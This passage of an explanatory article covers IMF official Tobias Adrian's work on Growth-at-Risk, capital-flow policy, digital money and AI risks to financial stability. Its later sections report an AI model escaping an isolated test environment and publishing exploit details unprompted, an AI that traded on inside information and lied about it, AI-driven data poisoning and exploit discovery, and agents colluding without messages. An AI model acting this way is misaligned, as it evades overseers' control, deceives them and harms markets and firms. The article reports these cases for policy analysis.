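Nellie Liang, who wrote the 2018 paper with Adrian, argued in a comment published with the article that the test was biased against financial data, because the global factor already contains them and the financial factor captures only what is left. She instead used an index of real activity that contains no financial data, and removed from the Chicago Fed's financial index everything it had in common with that index. Tighter financial conditions still went with a much larger fall in the 5th percentile than in the median. This is a fair answer on what counts as financial information, but Liang fitted her lines to past data, so she did not show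 that the method forecasts well.

She also addressed the measure's purpose, agreeing that financial data cannot predict shocks such as a pandemic but arguing that they can reveal vulnerabilities, such as hedge funds that would have to sell quickly if prices fell. Mark Gertler, the other commentator, found the forecasting result convincing but warned against concluding that finance is unimportant. In most theories, financial trouble and falling output worsen each other at the same time, and the test leaves out that shared movement. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues still want regulators to limit financial fragility, because it probably makes recessions worse.

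Later research has partly restored the case for using financial data as predictors. Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026) built separate financial indices for different percentiles of US growth, which forecast the whole range of outcomes considerably better than competing models did. Credit and risk indicators were more informative about bad outcomes, while leverage moved more with the median. This is slightly at odds with the expectation that leverage, the subject of Adrian's earlier research, is the best sign of danger.

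Adrian also widened his own list of predictors in *Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used an algorithm to choose among many variables. The paper found that financial, labour-market and housing variables all drive downside risk in the United States, and that their importance changes over time. On this evidence, Growth-at-Risk is better for gauging how exposed an economy is than for giving early warning of a recession, and its percentile estimates are only approximate.

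### The Integrated Policy Framework

Growth-at-Risk helps a government see that it is exposed, but not decide how to respond. The Integrated Policy Framework, which IMF staff developed to help countries cope with swings in international capital flows, addresses that decision. When foreign investors leave a country, the textbook advice is to let its currency fall, which makes its exports cheaper, and to use interest rates to control inflation. The framework sets out when a country might also buy or sell foreign currency, control capital flows, or use prudential rules, which limit the risks that banks and borrowers take.

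Debt in foreign currency is the clearest case. Suppose a company has assets worth 120 million pesos and owes $100 million, at one peso to the dollar, so its equity is 20 million pesos. If the dollar rises to 1.25 pesos, the debt grows to 125 million pesos and the company is insolvent, even though its business has not changed. When many companies are in this position, a falling currency can cause a recession instead of softening one. Raising interest rates may support the currency but also hurts the same borrowers.

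| Condition in the country | Why a floating currency may not be enough | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Banks or companies owe a lot in foreign currency | A fall in the currency makes their debts heavier | Prudential limits on such debt in good times; selling foreign currency in a crisis |
| Few traders in the currency market | A modest outflow can move the exchange rate far too much | Selling foreign currency reserves |
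| People doubt that inflation will stay low | A weaker currency quickly raises prices and wages | Selling reserves, so that interest rates have to rise less |
| Foreign money pours in through lenders that prudential rules do not reach | Risky debt builds up | Temporary controls on inflows |

A country with deep markets and little foreign-currency debt has less reason to use any of these extra tools. Selling reserves also uses them up, and a government may be tempted to defend an exchange rate that ought to fall. The hard part in practice is judging whether a market is malfunctioning or investors have good reasons to leave.

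When Adrian left, the IMF credited him with a "central role" in advancing the framework, according to Financial Nigeria's *Tobias Adrian to leave the IMF in August* (2026). His publications are firmer evidence, since he wrote a quantitative model for the framework with four others in 2020. Economists in the Research Department, then under Gita Gopinath, also contributed by producing a companion model.

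### Digital money and tokenization

In his work on digital money, Adrian returned to a question from his study of shadow banking about what makes a private promise to pay as safe as cash. In *The Rise of Digital Money* (2021), he and his IMF colleague Tommaso Mancini-Griffoli sorted forms of money by who issues them, how stable their value is and what technology they use. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. It can look the same as a bank deposit on a phone, but it lacks a bank's public backing, so its holder depends on the issuer's assets, much as an investor in a money market fund did in 2008.

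One of their proposals was to let private issuers hold enough reserves at the central bank to fully back the digital money they issue. Customers would then have little reason to run. But customers might also move their savings out of ordinary banks, which would have to find other funding for their loans.

Payments between countries are often slow because each country has its own payment system and rules. In a 2023 paper, Adrian, Mancini-Griffoli, Rod Garratt and Dong He proposed "trust bridges", shared technical rules that would connect the national systems while letting each country keep its own currency, capital controls and checks against money laundering.

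Tokenization extends the same technology from money to other assets. A tokenized bond is an entry on a shared digital ledger, and a program can transfer the bond and the payment for it at the same moment, so neither side has to trust the other to deliver. Adrian's department advised member countries on tokenized money and finance. The October 2026 GFSR, the first after he left, had one chapter on tokenization and another on hedge funds, according to the IMF's *Coming Soon* (2026). The April issue had included a short study of the growing flow of stablecoins into emerging markets.

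### Departure and present position

On 8 June 2026, the IMF announced that Adrian would step down on 31 August. Lawder of Reuters wrote that Adrian had led the department through the pandemic, the inflation that followed, tariff turmoil and the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran. The IMF said that he had decided to leave, but no reason appears in the published accounts.

Kristalina Georgieva, the Managing Director, praised his "exceptional intellectual leadership at a time of extraordinary global uncertainty" and said that he had made the GFSR a leading voice on financial risks. This was an employer's tribute, and she had used the same words about the departing chief economist a month earlier, according to Ada Derana's *Pierre‑Olivier Gourinchas to Step Down as IMF Economic Counsellor* (2026). Her statement that MCM worked with more than 100 countries a year is more informative about the size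 of the job, but does not show how much good the advice did.

Adrian kept publishing until his last week in the role. *Rethinking Central Bank Communication in an Uncertain World* (Adrian, 2026), a blog post of 26 August, argued that central banks should explain how they would respond to changing conditions instead of committing to a fixed path for policy.

On 24 September, Georgieva announced that she intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel, a German economist on the European Central Bank's Executive Board, as Adrian's successor. According to the IMF (2026), Schnabel is due to start on 4 January 2027, four months after his last day.

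Adrian's present position is unclear. The summary of Jeffery's (2026) interview, *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, published on 26 November, describes him as an "IMF adviser". He may have stayed on in an advisory role, or the label may be imprecise. No public announcement of a new post has clarified which.

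## How did Adrian come to address AI, and what is Adrian's view?

Adrian first spoke about AI at length in 2021, but it became one of his main subjects only in 2026. In his view, AI makes finance more efficient but can also make many firms fail or sell assets at the same time, faster than the authorities can respond. He wanted regulators to prepare for this but did not ask them to slow the technology down.

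### Early remarks

In June 2021 Adrian spoke to a European Parliament working group about large technology companies in finance. *BigTech in Financial Services* (Adrian, 2021) cites a Bank of England survey in which more than 70 percent of banks and 80 percent of insurers relied on two companies for cloud computing power and storage. Adrian warned that such companies may already be "too-critical-to-fail" because an outage at one could disrupt the whole financial sector.

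That October he gave a speech on AI itself, *AI and Regtech* (Adrian, 2021), a week after IMF staff had published a long paper on the subject, *Powering the Digital Economy* (Boukherouaa, Shabsigh and colleagues, 2021). The speech already included many of the dangers he would list later. If firms' models assess risk in similar ways, a shock can spread quickly. A model's output may be impossible to explain. Attackers can also "poison" the data a model learns from, so that it misclassifies what they want to hide. Adrian also imagined a closed loop in which AI programs grant credit, check compliance and supervise one another directly. Still, he advised regulators to broadly welcome the technology.

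AI then remained a minor topic in his public writing. No title on Adrian's own list of blog posts, which runs to February 2026, mentions AI, though a post from March 2023 deals with cyber threats.

### The 2024 work on capital markets

In June 2024 the IMF and WIFPR, a Wharton School initiative, held a conference in Washington on technology, AI and cyber risk. Adrian and Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at Wharton, gave the welcome. The first paper on the programme, which Goldstein co-wrote, was about AI-powered trading and collusion between algorithms (WIFPR, 2024).

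Adrian did not expect AI to trade on its own soon. In a speech in Shanghai on 6 September, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2024), he said that leading investment firms had used machine learning for at least ten years, and that language models now helped them read bond contracts and earnings reports. But the jump to autonomous financial agents "still seems far off". Market participants wanted a human to oversee trades, partly because someone has to be accountable for losses.

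His more immediate worry was speed. Japanese and US shares had dropped sharply on 5 August, and hedge funds' algorithms had reportedly made the turmoil worse by reacting at once to the downward trend. Adrian compared this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. If AI made such moves bigger and faster, he said, regulators might have to reconsider how much traders can borrow and how much margin (collateral against possible losses) they must post.

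The October 2024 GFSR had a chapter on the same subject, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues, 2024). Adrian's department produced it, but he is not one of its authors. Few traders used generative AI yet, so the staff looked for indirect evidence. They interviewed investors, technology suppliers and regulators, and used job-market data, some of it from LinkedIn, as Diaby and Lim, two of the chapter's authors, explain in *Analyzing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Capital Market Activities*. They also counted patents. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (Abbas, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of AI content in patent applications for algorithmic trading rose from 19 percent in 2017 to more than 50 percent in every year since 2020.

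Because years can pass between an application and a working product, patents are a reasonable guide to what firms plan but do not show how much trading AI does. Market participants told IMF staff they expected more high-frequency trading with AI, especially in assets that are easy to sell, such as shares and government bonds. The staff also thought trading could shift further towards nonbanks, which tend to have newer computer systems and fewer rules to follow.

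Later that year, in an interview published by Knowledge at Wharton, Goldstein asked Adrian whether AI might cause the next financial crisis. Adrian replied, "It's a little bit too early to say."

### How one flaw can hit many banks

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. A week later, Adrian presented the spring GFSR to the press. He urged governments to "stay at the frontier of all of these threats", as Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reported. According to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), the Fund had by then been helping its members with cybersecurity for more than eight years.

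The detailed argument came in June, in an IMF Note that Adrian wrote with four colleagues. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, argue that the main danger is the scale of attacks, more than any new type of attack. The mechanism works like this:

1. Banks, exchanges and payment systems run much of the same software and rent computers from the same cloud companies.
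2. An AI model finds a flaw in one of these shared components. Mythos, for instance, found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system.
3. The same attack now works against every firm that has the flaw. Attackers once needed scarce experts and a lot of time for each target, and AI removes much of that limit.
4. Attackers reach many firms before the software's maker has issued a repair and the firms have installed it.
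5. Several firms lose payments or trading systems at once. Customers and lenders then withdraw money even from firms that are still working, and those firms may have to sell assets quickly to raise cash.

The fourth step has the best evidence. The Note cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that after breaking into one computer, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach others on the network, 65 percent less than a year earlier. In October 2026, IMF staff reported that software makers had almost no time to repair a flaw before attackers used it in more than 70 percent of that year's cases, more than double the share in 2021. Defenders have less time, but these figures don't measure how much of the change AI caused.

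The last step is more speculative. Adrian and colleagues cite outages in the euro area's payment services in 2025 and at the Bank of England in 2023 as proof that operational problems can reach core markets. They do not present either outage as an AI attack, and neither led to a financial crisis.

In *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, an IMF blog post of 7 May 2026, Adrian and two co-authors noted that the financial system still had some protection because specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code and few people had access to the strongest AI models. They expected both advantages to erode quickly. Poorer countries are more exposed because their banks often install software fixes later and have fewer security experts.

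Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before software is released and to spot intruders. But the Note assumes that some attacks will succeed, so its priorities are to divide networks to keep an intruder in one part from reaching the rest, and to restore services quickly.

### Risks in trading and lending

Adrian gave his broadest account of AI in a speech on 30 June 2026 at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026) covers lending, trading and risk management. On 23 July he published a blog post for central banks, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026).

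The post describes how a crash can happen when many funds use AI models trained on much the same data. When bad news comes out, most of the models sell within seconds. Prices fall, and the fall prompts them to sell again, even though every program is working as its owner intended. Adrian therefore expected future flash crashes to come less from coding errors and more from many systems reacting in parallel. He also thought well-governed AI could correct human biases and make decisions more varied. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether firms use different models and data.

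At Sintra he added that fast, automated trading may spread to assets that are hard to sell. Generative AI lets a firm write and test a trading strategy quickly, which makes it cheaper to enter markets such as corporate debt. Adrian had said in 2024 that this could make these markets more liquid. But trading in many of these assets is harder to halt in a panic. A stock exchange can use a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large price move, while many bonds and private assets trade directly between firms, with no central exchange that could stop everyone at once.

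Reliance on a few providers creates a separate problem, because firms can fail together even if their strategies differ. If fifty banks run their fraud checks or trading systems through one cloud or AI company, an outage at that company stops those systems at all fifty banks. The cause could be an attack, a technical fault or a political dispute between countries. Adrian warned that regulators could make this worse by approving only a small set of suppliers.

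Another risk is that nobody can explain some of a model's decisions. In ordinary automated trading, a risk manager can read the code to see why the program sold. Adrian told Goldstein in 2024 that this is impossible with a generative model's own decisions, although people can still check any code the model writes. In lending, a model may seem to pick good borrowers for years while the economy grows, then misjudge them when defaults rise, and its owner may not know which of its assumptions failed.

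His position on agentic AI, meaning systems that make and carry out decisions with little or no human approval at each step, changed the most. At Sintra, less than two years after calling autonomous agents far off, he discussed markets in which such systems trade with one another and said that they may promote collusion. Human traders usually have to communicate to collude, which leaves evidence. Programs that adapt to each other's behaviour might settle on mutually profitable prices without exchanging messages, and regulators could struggle to detect it. Adrian did not claim that entirely agentic markets already existed, and he gave no example of collusion in a real one, but he now treated them as a problem for regulators to work on.

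His remedies, from the Sintra speech, the July post and the IMF Note, were mostly extensions of existing regulation:

| Risk | What Adrian proposed |
|---|---|
| Similar models sell together | Collect data on which models firms use; run stress tests that include the speed of AI decisions and how they interact |
| Automation reaches less liquid markets | Check whether circuit breakers and similar tools still work there |
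| Many firms depend on one provider | Map these dependencies; set minimum standards for key providers; plan for outages that hit many firms |
| Nobody can explain a decision | Make clear who is responsible; require enough understanding to judge a model's controls and robustness |
| One flaw exposes many firms | Limit how far intruders can move; rehearse attacks together with the market panic that could follow |

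For the authorities' own use of AI, he wanted it to support supervisors' judgement and not replace it.

Several of these proposals go back to the 2024 chapter, after which the IMF recommended regular maps of firms' dependencies and a review of circuit breakers and margin rules. The proposals are sensible but general. For example, Adrian did not say how similar two firms' models may be before a regulator should step in, or what the regulator should do then.

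### Are AI companies overvalued?

Adrian also asked at Sintra whether the high share prices of AI companies were themselves a systemic risk. Earlier in 2026, valuation pressure in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was around the 95th percentile, meaning it had been lower about 95 percent of the time in the past. By June it was closer to the 80th percentile.

Adrian saw no classic bubble, at least so far. He reasoned that prices were not rising on hope alone, because profits had kept beating expectations. Investors were also still distinguishing between companies, bidding up some chipmakers but selling shares in software firms whose business AI might destroy. In a bubble, he would expect prices to rise across the whole sector.

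Debt worried Adrian more. The largest technology companies were borrowing to build data centres, and raised about half of the money in credit markets. Amazon alone had issued about $54 billion of bonds in March. Chips can become obsolete quickly, while the loans may run for much longer. For example, a company might borrow $50 billion for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five. After five years it would still owe the $50 billion, but would have to buy new chips to stay in business. If the first chips had not earned enough, it would have to borrow more on top of the old debt, just when lenders had reason to doubt that it could repay. Adrian said that free open-source models and price competition between the leading AI companies could hold profits down.

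Speaking about stocks in general before the IMF's autumn meetings in 2025, Adrian said that a fall in share prices would probably not threaten stability in itself, but could force some nonbanks to sell, with losses that might spread to banks, according to MNI's *IMF’s Adrian Sees Risks From Frothy Stocks*.

IMF staff sounded more worried in the October 2026 GFSR, which came out six weeks after Adrian left. In their summary of the report, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) named an AI-driven market correction as one of three key risks. They highlighted circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another and promise to buy one another's products. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that agrees to buy $10 billion of chips. If the developer gets into trouble, the chipmaker loses sales and its investment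 loses value.

The staff reviewed 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Even if all $950 billion of funding went towards those promises, another $450 billion would have to come from customers or new investors.

This weakens Adrian's first argument against a bubble, because strong sales are less reassuring when the seller has helped to pay for them. It does not contradict him outright, since he had said that everything depended on whether profits lasted. Vamvakidis and Wu suggested capital requirements and concentration limits for banks' exposure to the AI sector, whereas Adrian, at Sintra, had proposed no specific limit on this lending.

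### Danielsson on faster crises

Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics, a critic of CoVaR, has worked out in more detail what AI might do in a crisis. In slides for a supervision conference, *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025), he starts with every firm's choice after a shock to run or stay. If the others stay, selling is a mistake and buying at low prices is profitable. If the others run, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Each firm therefore tries to guess what the others will do and act before them.

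AI speeds up both the guess and the trade. If the programs stay in the market, they buy, and it calms down sooner than it would have with human traders, but if they run, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. This supports Adrian's concern about speed. It also adds to that concern, because the same programs can steady the market after a small shock and wreck it after a large one, so their good behaviour in ordinary turbulence is poor evidence of how they will behave in a crisis.

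Danielsson also doubts that AI can learn to handle crises. They are rare (one in 43 years, by his estimate) and each differs in its details, so AI would have little data on the events for which firms need it most. Adrian raised the same question about lending models in a downturn but left the answer open.

Adrian and Danielsson differ more on remedies. Adrian wanted supervisors to understand models well enough to judge their controls, though he admitted that agentic systems may make this hard. Danielsson thinks opaque AI is inevitable. He argues that model-generated explanations of decisions are often wrong, and that forcing firms to open up their models would help competitors and attackers. He is also sceptical of switching AI off in an emergency, because firms may depend on it to operate. Adrian reported in 2024 that market participants had given assurances that a human would stay involved,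 but Danielsson does not believe such promises will hold if removing the human saves enough money.

Instead, Danielsson wants authorities to run their own AI systems, which could query firms' systems directly, and central banks to set up emergency lending that starts automatically. If that lending is certain to start once prices fall by, say, 10 percent, trading programs have nothing to gain from planning for a deeper fall. Danielsson accepts that firms may then take more risk or deliberately push prices to the trigger, but argues that careful design can limit this. Adrian's 2026 proposals include nothing this fast. If Danielsson is right that a crisis could unfold in minutes or hours, better data and stress tests would help authorities beforehand but would be of little use once it had begun.

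Both men argue mostly from theory and earlier market crashes. Neither cites a financial crisis that AI caused.

### Alignment and loss of control

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue what people intend, and "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct or stop it. Adrian has touched on both, but only when discussing finance and cybersecurity.

He comes nearest in the IMF Note, where he and his colleagues cite a point made by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, that misaligned AI systems can undermine financial stability even when nobody means harm. They also describe a test in which Mythos escaped from an isolated computer environment, reached the internet and published details of an exploit without being told to. They call the governance of the most advanced AI "largely voluntary and developer-led", and ask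 for international coordination and robust safety tests, including tests of how autonomously a system can act.

In the Note and in his 2026 speech and posts, Adrian does not say how likely a wider loss of human control is, or whether AI could threaten humanity. The summary of Jeffery's November 2026 interview lists AI among the threats to financial resilience but does not answer either question, so Adrian's view on them is unknown.

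Other economists in his field have been more explicit. Danielsson lists misalignment and loss of human control among the main risks of AI. He cites a 2024 experiment in which an AI system was told to obey securities law and maximise profits, but traded on inside information and lied about it. Markus Brunnermeier, Adrian's co-author on CoVaR, took up the subject at the Jackson Hole central banking conference in August 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), he argues that AI agents may learn how people think without people being able to understand them, which could make misalignment impossible to detect. He recommends keeping some markets separate, so that humans can still run them if the others fail.
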